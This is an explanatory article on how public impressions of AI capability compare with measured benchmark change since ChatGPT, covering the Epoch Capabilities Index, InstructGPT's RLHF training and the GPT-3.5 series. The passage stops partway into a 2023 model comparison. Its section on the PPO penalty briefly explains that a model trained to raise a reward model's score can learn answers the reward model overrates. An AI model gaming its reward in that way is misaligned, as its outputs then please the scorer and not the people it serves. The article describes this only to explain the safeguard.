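# Perceived jumps in AI capability and measured benchmark change since ChatGPT

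## What a jump in AI capability means and how it is measured

ChatGPT is a chatbot, a program that answers typed messages in ordinary language. When the American company OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022, many people thought artificial intelligence (AI) had suddenly become much more capable. Most of the improvement measured by tests had come earlier. OpenAI built ChatGPT on a model that finished training early in 2022, and before the release programmers could already buy access to closely related models that scored about the same on tests as ChatGPT.

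People use the word "jump" for both a sudden change in what people believe AI can do (a perceived jump) and a difference between two models' scores on the same test or index (a measured change). A perceived jump can happen without a measured change, and vice versa.

A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict what comes next. A base model has had only this training, so it may well continue a question with more questions. Instruction tuning is further training that makes the model answer the question. Before ChatGPT, OpenAI sold its language models mainly through an API (application programming interface), which lets programmers send requests to a model from their own software. Testers score the model itself, often through the API, while most people use only a product built on it, with an interface, price and usage limits set by the company.

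### Benchmarks and saturation

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. GSM8K, for example, consists of school-level arithmetic word problems, and a model's score is the share it answers correctly. The frontier is the best measured performance of any released model at a given date. Companies also have stronger unreleased models, so the frontier lags behind the best models that exist.

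A benchmark is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. *Interpreting ECI*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, puts the usual time to saturation at one to three years. Before GPT-5 appeared in August 2025, OpenAI's o3 had reached 93% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across academic subjects, and its o4-mini had reached 99% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. When Epoch AI tried to compare GPT generations directly, it found that most tests on which GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had scored appreciably were saturated by the time GPT-5 was released.

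### Putting different tests on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from Epoch AI addresses this problem by combining many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI's *Overview* explains that when one model is tested on several benchmarks, its scores show how hard those benchmarks are relative to each other. A few results from *Interpreting ECI* show how this links benchmarks. OTIS Mock AIME is a practice paper for a school mathematics competition, and FrontierMath contains much harder problems, some at research level.

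| Model | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B (Meta, February 2023) | 54% | – | – |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, March 2023) | 92% | 1% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic, June 2024) | – | 7% | 1% |
| GPT-5, medium setting (OpenAI, August 2025) | – | 87% | 25% |

LLaMA-65B and GPT-5 have no test in common in this table, but the two models listed between them connect the columns. The links are weak because several of the shared scores are close to zero. The real index uses far more data. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models. Epoch first rescales multiple-choice results so that guessing counts as zero, and it allows for known faults in a test. For example, the first version of FrontierMath had errors in 43% of the problems in its three lower tiers, so a perfect score was impossible.

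The index borrows its mathematics from educational testing, where examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model a capability C, which is its ECI score, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. One logistic formula links them:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

When a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The slope sets how fast the score rises around that point. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML has a slope of 0.08. A model with an ECI of 150 is 4.6 points above both. On ARC-AGI, 0.21 × 4.6 is about 0.97, and the formula gives an expected score of 72%. On WeirdML it gives 59%. For a model with an ECI of 140, the expected scores are 25% on ARC-AGI and 39% on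 WeirdML. The same ten-point gain in capability therefore raises the score by 47 percentage points on ARC-AGI and 20 on WeirdML, so someone who follows a single benchmark can easily misjudge the size of an advance.

The formula also shows that scores barely rise once a benchmark is saturated. Between an ECI of 170 and one of 180, the expected ARC-AGI score rises by about half a percentage point. Scores near the ceiling therefore give less precise estimates of ECI. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with a simplified version of the index. A score of 50% on FrontierMath's hardest tier implies an ECI of 161.6, give or take 0.75, while a score of 95% implies 176, give or take 4.

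### Anchors, error ranges and versions

The data determine only the relative positions of models, so Epoch AI has to choose where the scale starts and how large a point is. It does this by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as the Celsius scale was once defined by the freezing and boiling points of water. Epoch explains that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150.

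Each score other than the two anchors comes with a 90% range for the model's position relative to those anchors. These ranges matter for claims about jumps because a new record can beat the old one by much less than the width of a range. In Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, GPT-4 scores 126.2, with a range from 120.8 to 130.1. Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released almost a year later, set a new record with 126.5, but the 0.3-point difference is too small to be evidence of improvement. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took the record in June 2026 with 162.5, against 161.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, but Claude Fable 5's range is more than six points wide.

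Epoch AI changed its method for calculating the index in November 2026. Its *Domain-specific ECI* describes the previous method, which chose the values that minimised the squared gap between predicted and observed scores. Epoch obtained the uncertainty ranges by refitting the index to resampled data. The new method is Bayesian and produces a probability distribution for each model's capability, which Epoch can use to compute the chance that one model is better than another. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 joint first. Under the new method, Astra has a 72% chance of being the more capable of the two, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

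Bogaart and colleagues put the average movement in scores at only about one point for models stronger than GPT-4, which excludes the weaker models of 2023. Epoch caps benchmark scores at 99.9% because a score of 100% would imply unlimited capability. Tim H (2026) objected in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the results depend on that choice. Unless a later date is given, the ECI scores below are from 1 September 2026 and use the older method. The index leaves out models from before 2023 because the data are too sparse, so ChatGPT's launch model has no score under either version.

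A higher score also has to be compared with the trend before it counts as a jump, because scores rise all the time, and the rate of increase has itself changed. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 under the new method in November 2026, five points above the previous record. Epoch's September trend line, extended to the week of that score, gives about 168, with a 90% prediction interval of roughly 164 to 174 for the next frontier model. Allowing for the change of method, Fable 5.2 is at the upper edge of the range expected from the trend.

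### What a single number leaves out

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, acknowledges that no single number captures a model's capabilities and justifies using one mainly by its simplicity. As a result, models with quite different strengths can receive the same score. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) splits the scale into four axes and adds human test-takers. In the summer of 2026, frontier models were reaching the level of a skilled generalist on the agentic axis, which covers work over many steps, but human experts still led on the fluid intelligence axis. High scores also do not guarantee competent office work. In a trial described in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, six models attempted tasks from Epoch's own staff, and none of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard for an employee.

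The distances between models matter more than their order for studying jumps, but they are less certain. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a similar capability scale to adjust AI prices for quality, then removed the benchmarks that showed signs of contamination, where test questions may have leaked into training data. The ranking of models barely changed, with an agreement of 0.998, but the spacing changed enough to shift the estimated yearly change in prices by 0.49 log points, compared with a headline estimate of a 0.73 log point fall. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that the problem exists in principle because, as with IQ, what counts as an equal step depends on modelling assumptions. These objections do not invalidate the ECI, partly because a gain of twenty points is also clear in the raw scores, but they are a reason to distrust arguments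 that depend on two or three points.

### Time horizon

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes another measure that spans several generations of models. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human working time. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A horizon of two hours means that the model succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a person two hours, not that the model works for two hours. A stricter success rate, such as 80%, gives a shorter horizon. Because the growth has been roughly exponential, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* uses the logarithm of the horizon, so that a rise from four minutes to eight counts as much as one from four hours to eight. When Epoch launched the ECI,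 five points on it corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon. METR's results are now among the benchmarks used to calculate the ECI, so agreement between the two measures is weaker support for either.

### Signs of a perceived jump

Nobody measures belief about AI from day to day, so the evidence for a perceived jump is indirect. The most plentiful kind is usage data. People who find a system newly capable tend to use it more. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that near-daily use of AI had more than doubled. But usage also rises when a company cuts prices or builds a chatbot into software people already have.

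Public attention, measured by news coverage and web searches, changes within hours of a release. It also responds to advertising and alarm, and a person who searches for a product's name may have no view of what it can do. In surveys, pollsters ask people directly what they believe, but they have seldom questioned the same people shortly before a release that nobody expected.

Forecasts include a number and a date, so a forecast revised after a release is about the closest thing to a record of someone changing their mind. However, forecasters follow AI far more closely than the public does. Users' accounts give the most detail about what changed, because a programmer can describe a task that failed one month and worked the next. But these users chose to write about their experience, and people who noticed no change rarely do.

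### The reference point

People compare a new AI system with the last one they knew, whether from use or from hearsay. Suppose two people try Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. One last used GPT-4o, OpenAI's model of May 2024, which has an ECI of 128.8. The other has been using GPT-5.5 Pro. The gain is about 34 ECI points for the first person and 0.8 points, well within the error range, for the second.

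The reference point depends on versions and settings as well as dates. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 161.7, and GPT-5.5 Instant, which scored 143.6. A person who switched from Instant to Pro saw an 18-point increase, while the frontier rose by about 12 points in the ten months from GPT-5 to Fable 5. Epoch also takes each model's best result across settings. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 36% on OTIS Mock AIME without extended reasoning and 78% with it. The index reflects the higher score, but a user who never turned on extended reasoning would have experienced only the weaker performance.

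The public can perceive a jump in AI capability without any sudden improvement in the most advanced models. If many people whose impressions of AI are several years old try a current model within the same few weeks, they see several years of progress at once.

### Felt and measured change compared

Setting the two kinds of change against each other gives four combinations.

| | Large measured change | Small measured change |
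|---|---|---|
| **Felt** | Belief and scores rise together | Belief rises, scores barely do |
| **Not felt** | Unnoticed gain | Routine update |

Perceived capability and benchmark scores sometimes rise together, as most people assume, and both rose a lot with ChatGPT's launch. A small gain in scores can also feel large when it makes a model reliable enough to be worth using for some task. Routine updates are common and easily forgotten. For example, OpenAI's three versions of GPT-4o from May to November 2024 scored within 0.6 ECI points of each other.

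An unnoticed gain is a large measured change that most people do not perceive when it happens. Even attentive users can miss one, because their everyday requests act as a private benchmark, which can saturate like any other. GPT-4 already solved 92% of the problems in GSM8K, so someone who mainly wanted help with similar problems had little improvement left to notice. Over the next two and a half years, OpenAI's score on the competition paper rose from 1% to 87%.

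## 2020–2022: instruction tuning makes language models easier to use

To use GPT-3 in 2020, people needed OpenAI's permission and had to learn an unusual way of writing requests. OpenAI (2020) announced its API on 11 June as a private beta that people had to apply to join. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research*, the company admitted only qualified customers, who paid nothing for the first two months. By September, OpenAI (2020) had received tens of thousands of applications. OpenAI also reviewed each product built on GPT-3 before it went live, asking who would use it and how freely they could generate text. The company kept the model on its own servers, partly so that it could cut off misuse and partly because few others could have afforded to run a model of that size. OpenAI (2021) removed the waiting list for developers in supported countries on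 18 November, 17 months after the launch.

Customers sent GPT-3 a piece of text, called a prompt, and got back a continuation. GPT-3 was a base model, so they had to write the beginning of a document that the desired answer would naturally continue. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) gives examples. To get a passage explained simply, a customer might write as a parent whose second-grader had asked what it meant, paste in the passage, and then start a sentence introducing the parent's simpler version. With an instruction-tuned model, the customer could write "Summarize this for a second-grade student" and paste in the text.

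Customers could also use a few-shot prompt, which puts several worked examples before the real question. One such prompt includes the question of who Batman is, with its answer, followed by questions about two invented words. Each of those is answered with a question mark, to show GPT-3 how to respond when a question has no answer.

### The same request to two models

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) announced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 tuned to do what users ask. OpenAI compared the two models' responses to the request "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3 responded with more requests of the same kind, such as "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." InstructGPT wrote that people went to the moon, took pictures and sent them back so everyone could see them.

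Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 predicts what comes next as if the request were text on a random web page. A page with one such instruction could well be a list of exercises, so GPT-3's output was a reasonable prediction, although useless as an answer.

This kind of failure is weak evidence of what GPT-3 could do. Ouyang and colleagues asked it what a list in a short computer program was for. In the output they printed, GPT-3 turned the question into a multiple-choice quiz and left it unanswered, but they note that it answered in about half of their attempts.

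### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, choosing people who did well on a screening test. In the first step, the contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. This step, called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), used about 13,000 prompts. The contractors also had to write many of the prompts, because customers rarely sent GPT-3 plain instructions. OpenAI offered an early model trained this way to API customers in January 2021 and collected more prompts from people who tried it.

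For the second step, the contractors ranked several of the models' answers to the same prompt, usually between four and nine, from best to worst. They did this for about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, each with a preferred answer and a rejected one. From these pairs OpenAI trained a reward model, a separate language model that reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a score. Training minimised this loss:

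loss = −average over pairs of log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the answer the contractor preferred, y_l is the other answer, and r is the reward model's score. The function σ turns the difference between the two scores into a probability that a person would prefer y_w. If the preferred answer scores two points higher, that probability is 88% and the loss is 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the probability is 12% and the loss is 2.13, so training raises the preferred answer's score relative to the other's. Because the loss depends only on the difference between scores, OpenAI shifted them so that the contractors' own written answers averaged zero.

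The reward model agreed with the contractors about as often as they agreed with each other. When trained on some contractors' preferences, it predicted that group's preferences 72.4% of the time and other contractors' preferences 69.6% of the time. Two contractors agreed on 72.6% of comparisons.

The third step was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things out and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. Together with the reward model, it makes up reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The tuned model wrote answers to about 31,000 customer prompts, and the reward model scored them in place of a person. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then adjusted the tuned model to increase this objective:

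objective = E[ r(x, y) − β log( π_RL(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) ) ] + γ E[ log π_RL(x) ]

E means an average. The first average is over customer prompts x and the model's answers y, and r(x, y) is again the reward model's score. π_RL(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and π_SFT(y|x) is the probability that the model from the first step gave it. The β term penalizes the model in training for drifting away from that starting model. OpenAI set β to 0.02, so an answer that has become 100 times as likely as it was at the start loses about 0.09 points of reward.

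The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates people's judgments, so a model trained to raise its score can learn to give answers that the reward model overrates. When Ouyang and colleagues tried different penalty strengths, people gave poor ratings both to models trained with no penalty and to models trained with one 100 times stronger than the final setting. The last term, weighted by γ, rewards the model for continuing to predict ordinary text from GPT-3's original training data. OpenAI added it to keep test performance from falling.

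Instruction tuning took little computing power. Training the largest InstructGPT model with reinforcement learning used 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, compared with 3,640 for the original training of GPT-3.

### What the raters preferred

OpenAI trained InstructGPT in three sizes, with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts). The largest was the same size as the full GPT-3. In the main test, contractors ranked different models' answers to each prompt. The prompts came from API customers whose data OpenAI had not used for training.

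The contractors preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which is about 135 times larger. Ouyang and colleagues show this through each model's win rate against a common opponent, the 175-billion-parameter model trained only on demonstrations. They also compared the largest InstructGPT directly with several versions of GPT-3 of the same size:

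| Opponent | Share of comparisons won by InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% ± 3 |
| GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt | 71% ± 4 |
| GPT-3 tuned on FLAN | 78% ± 4 |
| GPT-3 tuned on T0 | 79% ± 4 |

The few-shot prompt was a serious attempt to help GPT-3. Two researchers each spent an hour looking for text that would get GPT-3 to follow instructions, and the team used the text that scored highest with the reward model.

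FLAN and T0 are collections of academic language tasks rewritten as instructions. Tuning GPT-3 on about a million examples from either collection made it better than plain GPT-3 for customers' purposes, but only about as good as GPT-3 with the few-shot prompt. One reason is that the academic tasks were mostly different from what customers asked for. Classification and question answering made up about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Academic tests tend to use tasks that a program can mark, so they covered much of this work poorly.

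The comparison may have favoured InstructGPT for two reasons. First, some of the raters had also produced its training data, so the model might have learned their tastes. OpenAI hired a second group who had produced none of the data and had not taken the screening test, and they preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. Second, most of the test prompts came from people who were already using an early InstructGPT and wrote prompts suited to it. The results were similar on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, although the largest InstructGPT models did slightly worse than on the other prompts.

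Another weakness is that usually only one contractor judged each comparison. The contractors had not sent the prompts themselves, so they had to guess what the customers wanted. The customers were also not typical of the public. For most of the project, OpenAI chose API users from a waiting list that started with its own employees, so the group over-represented people in those employees' networks.

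The raters' instructions affected the model's manner as well as its usefulness. When asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that there were too many unpredictable factors to know. The researchers suspect that it hedged so much because they had told raters to reward humility about uncertain claims. It also answered questions as if their false premises were true, and generated several theories about why it is important to eat socks after meditating.

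On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should use only the text provided, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The gain on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, was less clear. In the first version of the paper, Ouyang and colleagues reported that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. In the version published at the NeurIPS conference, they say only that it did so "more often", and they thank two outside researchers for pointing out that the automatic scoring had exaggerated the gain.

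On 27 January 2022, OpenAI made updated InstructGPT models the default in its API. Developers could therefore use models that followed plain instructions ten months before ChatGPT was released, but most of the public had never used the API and had no reason to notice the change.

### The alignment tax

People liked the tuned GPT-3, but the tuning made it worse at some academic tests. Researchers call the loss an alignment tax when it comes from aligning a model with what its users want. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt included worked examples. Higher scores are better, but the tests use different scales.

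| Test | GPT-3 | RLHF without ordinary text | InstructGPT (RLHF with ordinary text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0, questions about a passage | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, counting and arithmetic about a passage | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a plausible continuation | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

The researchers tried to prevent the losses in the smallest model by strengthening the penalty for drifting from the starting model, but even a penalty 100 times the usual strength did not bring the scores back. They had much more success mixing in text from GPT-3's original training data, with eight pieces of text for every answer the model wrote during reinforcement learning. As the last column shows, this recovered most of the losses and raised HellaSwag above its original score, with little effect on the raters' preferences.

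It did not remove the tax completely. Without worked examples in the prompt, InstructGPT scored 15.2 on DROP, against 27.5 for GPT-3. Raters preferred InstructGPT's answers in 85% of comparisons, but someone who followed only these four tests would have concluded that it was roughly equal to GPT-3 or slightly worse.

### Whether tuning reveals ability or adds it

OpenAI suggested that its method "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that users found hard to bring out with prompts. It reasoned that tuning could teach the model little that was new, because it used less than 2% of the computing power and data of the original training. If so, much of the improvement users noticed came from making existing abilities easier to use.

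Several early results fit this account. GPT-3 could answer the question about the program, but not reliably. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) tested whether models could follow feedback telling them to remove offensive words from a sentence. On this task, model size affected success far more than tuning did. The largest GPT-3 succeeded 38.5% of the time and the InstructGPT of the same size 35.6%, a difference small enough to be chance, while the smallest versions of both succeeded less than 2% of the time.

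*LIMA* (2023) generalized the idea as the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in its initial training, and that tuning mainly teaches it which format to use with people. If so, a small number of examples should be enough for tuning, and *LIMA* used only 1,000.

The few-shot comparison is harder to interpret. Giving the untuned model a few-shot prompt reduced InstructGPT's share of raters' choices from 85% to 71%. If the prompt had fully made up for the lack of tuning, that share would have fallen to about 50%. The remaining advantage could come from something that tuning added, or from the limits of a single prompt that researchers had found in an hour.

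*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) provides more direct evidence against the strong version of the claim. It compared a copy of Meta's Llama 3 8B tuned on LIMA's 1,000 general examples with others tuned on 1,000 examples of a particular task, such as school arithmetic. The copies tuned on a particular task did much better on it. If models lacked only the right format for answering people, the copy tuned on general examples should have come closer to matching the task-specific copies.

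Part of the disagreement is about what it means for a model to "have" an ability. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose a way to measure it. They define the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on it. They then ask how short the program can be if it may use a trained model:

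C(task at score δ, given the model) = the length of the shortest program that uses the model and scores at least δ

The program can contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the model's parameters, so the measure can compare all these ways of adapting a model on one scale. If a difficult task needs only a short program once the model is available, most of the necessary information was already in the model. Nobody can compute the true minimum length, so the researchers searched for short programs and reported the shortest they found.

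Some of these programs were very short. With one of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes), the 32-billion-parameter version of the open model Olmo 3 solved 72.2% of GSM8K's arithmetic problems. Before adaptation, the tested models solved between 2.6% and 29.6%. The original training was essential, since a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 with random parameters never got above 1.1% however it was adapted, while the trained version reached 67.6%.

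Later tuning made the same performance far easier to reach. Before tuning, the 7-billion-parameter model needed a program of about 5 million bits to do its best on GSM8K. Afterwards, going beyond 10,000 bits barely improved its score. Tuning also raised the best score the researchers could get, from 58.4% to 82.8% for SmolLM3, a smaller open model. The researchers note that developers had included GSM8K's training problems in the tuning of both models, which could explain part of the improvement.

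#### Newer kinds of tuning

Since 2024, developers have relied heavily on a different kind of reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. Researchers test whether this training adds ability by giving the base model many attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. A model that solves a problem on 5% of its attempts has a pass@1 of 5%, but a pass@64 of about 96%. If the base model matches the trained model when given enough attempts, reinforcement learning has mainly made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find.

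*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that base models could already produce the reasoning they showed after reinforcement learning. The range of problems they could solve often narrowed as training continued. Training a model on a stronger model's answers did add new patterns of reasoning. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 GSM8K problems that a small mathematics model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each, the base model solved all 29. The study also found that longer training could modestly improve reasoning.

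*Primitives and Paths* (2026) warns against treating pass@k as a perfect measure of what reasoning a base model contains. With enough attempts, a model can also reach the right number by faulty reasoning, especially on problems with short answers.

Results also differ for tasks that require using tools over several steps. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) gave models many attempts at such tasks and varied how many steps they could take. The model trained with reinforcement learning increased its lead over the base model as the number of attempts grew, the opposite of the usual result in mathematics. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning can teach new abilities when a task requires combining steps that the base model can't combine by itself.

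Ordinary reinforcement learning would also struggle to go beyond the base model because, when every attempt at a problem fails, no attempt earns more reward than another and training has nothing to reinforce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) addressed this by having a teacher help with a few problems at the edge of the model's ability. Once some attempts succeeded, training could reinforce them, and performance over 256 attempts improved more consistently than with the ordinary method.

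Tuning can also change how a model processes text, as well as how it formats its output, and these changes don't always improve the model. *Represented but misread* (2026) traced some of tuning's effects to the early layers of models, where they changed how information passes from a text to a question about it. After tuning, some models had less of the relevant information available when they answered.

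The later experiments can't settle what happened in 2022, because they involve different models and much more training on problems with checkable answers. For InstructGPT, I think the evidence favors the view that tuning mostly revealed abilities the model already had. Tuning used little computing power, GPT-3 could already do some of the tasks in OpenAI's demonstrations, and scores on academic tests changed much less than raters' preferences. But whether tuning reveals ability or adds it matters less to users than to researchers. On the 29 arithmetic problems, the base model was right on only 23.5% of single attempts, and a user who doesn't know the answer can't tell which of 64 attempts to believe.

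## 2022: test scores before and after ChatGPT

Some months before ChatGPT, OpenAI replaced the base model behind its best products, and few people outside the company knew. The InstructGPT models of January 2022 were tuned versions of GPT-3, while ChatGPT was a tuned version of GPT-3.5, a newer series trained on a mixture of text and program code. Only a programming test has scores for every stage, and on that test nearly all the improvement from GPT-3 to ChatGPT came before OpenAI tuned the new model for chat. On other tests, the chat tuning raised some scores and lowered others.

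### The GPT-3.5 series

Language researchers Fu, Peng and Khot (2022) reconstructed the history of the series in *How Does ChatGPT Obtain its Ability?*, published eleven days after ChatGPT's release.

| Model | Where and when people could use it | How OpenAI trained it |
|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 | API, in a test version, from between April and July 2022 | Base model, trained on text and code |
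| text-davinci-002 | API, from between March and June 2022 | code-davinci-002 with supervised instruction tuning |
| text-davinci-003 | API, from November 2022 | Instruction tuning with RLHF |
| ChatGPT | Free website, from 30 November 2022 | GPT-3.5 model tuned on conversations, with RLHF |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | API, from 1 March 2023 | Successor to text-davinci-003, optimised for chat |

The dates for the first two models are approximate. Fu and colleagues put text-davinci-002 in May or June 2022, while another record gives March.

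OpenAI offered code-davinci-002, the base model of the series, to programmers as Codex, a name it had already used for an older, smaller model in 2021. Fu and colleagues thought code-davinci-002 was probably the most capable model in the series even for ordinary language, especially when the prompt included worked examples. Developers could use it for free in December 2022, when the public was discovering ChatGPT.

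OpenAI made text-davinci-002 by training code-davinci-002 to imitate two kinds of answers: those written by contractors, and model-written ones that the contractors had given the top mark of 7 out of 7. It did not use a reward model to score the model's own attempts. Many users nevertheless assumed that OpenAI had used RLHF, because the InstructGPT paper described that method. OpenAI had disclosed only, in a side note, that the models on its API used a "similar but slightly different" one. In *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a writer on LessWrong admits to having spent months discussing the odd behaviour that RLHF had supposedly caused in text-davinci-002 with dozens of people, none of whom objected. The previous InstructGPT model, text-davinci-001, had not used RLHF either. API customers therefore seem to have received their first general-purpose RLHF model, text-davinci-003, in the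 same month that OpenAI released ChatGPT.

OpenAI first used the name GPT-3.5 publicly in an index of its models, published around the time of ChatGPT's launch. Until then, developers using text-davinci-002 had no clear sign that it was no longer a version of GPT-3.

ChatGPT's training differed from that of text-davinci-003 mainly in its data. According to OpenAI's launch post (2022), contractors wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these conversations with its InstructGPT data, converted into dialogue. It then applied RLHF, using contractors' rankings of alternative replies within a conversation.

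The launch post contained no benchmark scores, and outsiders could not easily produce their own. ChatGPT had no API, so researchers would have had to enter thousands of test questions through the website. Programmers soon automated this with a web browser, but Fu and colleagues still described standard testing as troublesome. Testing became straightforward in March 2023, when OpenAI put gpt-3.5-turbo on the API at a tenth of the price of text-davinci-003. By then, many people had been using ChatGPT for three months and had formed opinions of it.

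### The gain from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5

HumanEval scores are available from both ends of the period. Each problem describes a short Python function, and a solution counts only if the code passes automatic checks. The two early results come from *Reactor Mk.1 performances* (2024), a report on an unrelated model that recounts the benchmark's history. The two later ones come from *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (2024), a study of students who used code-davinci-002.

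| Model | HumanEval score |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | Almost none solved |
| First Codex (2021) | 28.8% |
| code-davinci-002 (2022) | 46% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo (March 2023) | 48% |

About 46 of the 48 points therefore came before ChatGPT existed. The remaining two points equal about three of HumanEval's 164 problems, too few to show that gpt-3.5-turbo was better at programming. The researchers who ran the student study had chosen code-davinci-002 in November 2022 as the most capable model for code. They later defended the choice by saying it was still as good on Python benchmarks as the model behind the free version of ChatGPT.

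HumanEval probably exaggerates the general improvement, because OpenAI trained the later models on a great deal of code and GPT-3 on little or none. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM, 2022), published in the same month as ChatGPT, made a broader comparison. Before HELM, developers had mostly chosen their own tests, and some prominent models had no test in common. HELM tested 30 models under standardised conditions on 42 scenarios, which are combinations of a task and a type of text. For the 16 most important scenarios, it measured seven qualities where possible, including accuracy, bias and robustness to small changes in wording.

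*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM) tested 30 models before ChatGPT existed and ranked them by how often each one beat the others in head-to-head comparisons. The GPT-3.5 model text-davinci-002 came first for accuracy, robustness and fairness. TNLG v2 came second for accuracy, with 530 billion parameters, about three times the estimated size of text-davinci-002. HELM listed text-davinci-002 as the second version of InstructGPT, so readers could easily have taken it for another tuned GPT-3.

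GPT-3.5 could also do some things that GPT-3 could hardly do, such as chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering. The original GPT-3 could not do this usefully and text-davinci-001 did it badly, but code-davinci-002 and text-davinci-002 did it well enough to solve multi-step problems. According to Fu and colleagues, code-davinci-002 had the best results of any model on important mathematics benchmarks, including GSM8K, when the prompt contained elaborate worked examples. The base model could also take in about 8,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words), compared with 2,048 for GPT-3.

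Fu and colleagues suspected that training on code had produced the reasoning ability. OpenAI collected 159 gigabytes of code for the first Codex, more than a quarter of the size of GPT-3's 570 gigabytes of text. Google's PaLM, which also learned from some code, could reason in steps too, and HELM found strong reasoning even in a 12-billion-parameter code model. The evidence is correlational, as Fu and colleagues acknowledge, and the models differed in other ways. But if they are right, one of the most important gains of 2022 came from the original training of GPT-3.5, before any tuning for instructions or conversation.

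Researchers with API access did notice the improvement. In 2022 Meta released OPT, an open model that Fu and colleagues considered a fair approximation of the original GPT-3. Many people who tried it after using text-davinci-002 dismissed it as "just bad", although a model of about that quality had drawn tens of thousands of applications for access two years earlier. These researchers were now comparing models with GPT-3.5. Most of the public hadn't used any earlier model in the series, so they encountered the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 all at once when they tried ChatGPT.

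Some informed observers also compared ChatGPT with GPT-3 rather than with OpenAI's more recent models. On 3 December, the technology newsletter Latent Space (2022) described ChatGPT as being as far ahead of GPT-3 as GPT-3 had been ahead of GPT-2. That comparison credits ChatGPT with all of OpenAI's progress since 2020. Yet the same article said text-davinci-003 might be enough for readers who only needed a single piece of text from a single prompt, though they would lose the ability to continue a conversation and revise the result.

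### Scores that moved both ways

In March 2023, researchers published a comparison of six OpenAI models: two from the GPT-3 series (the original model and text-davinci-001), plus code-davinci-002, text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo. They tested the models on nine kinds of language-understanding task, both with worked examples in the prompt (few-shot) and without them (zero-shot). Using only one kind of prompt would have been unfair, because base models depend more on examples than instruction-tuned models do.

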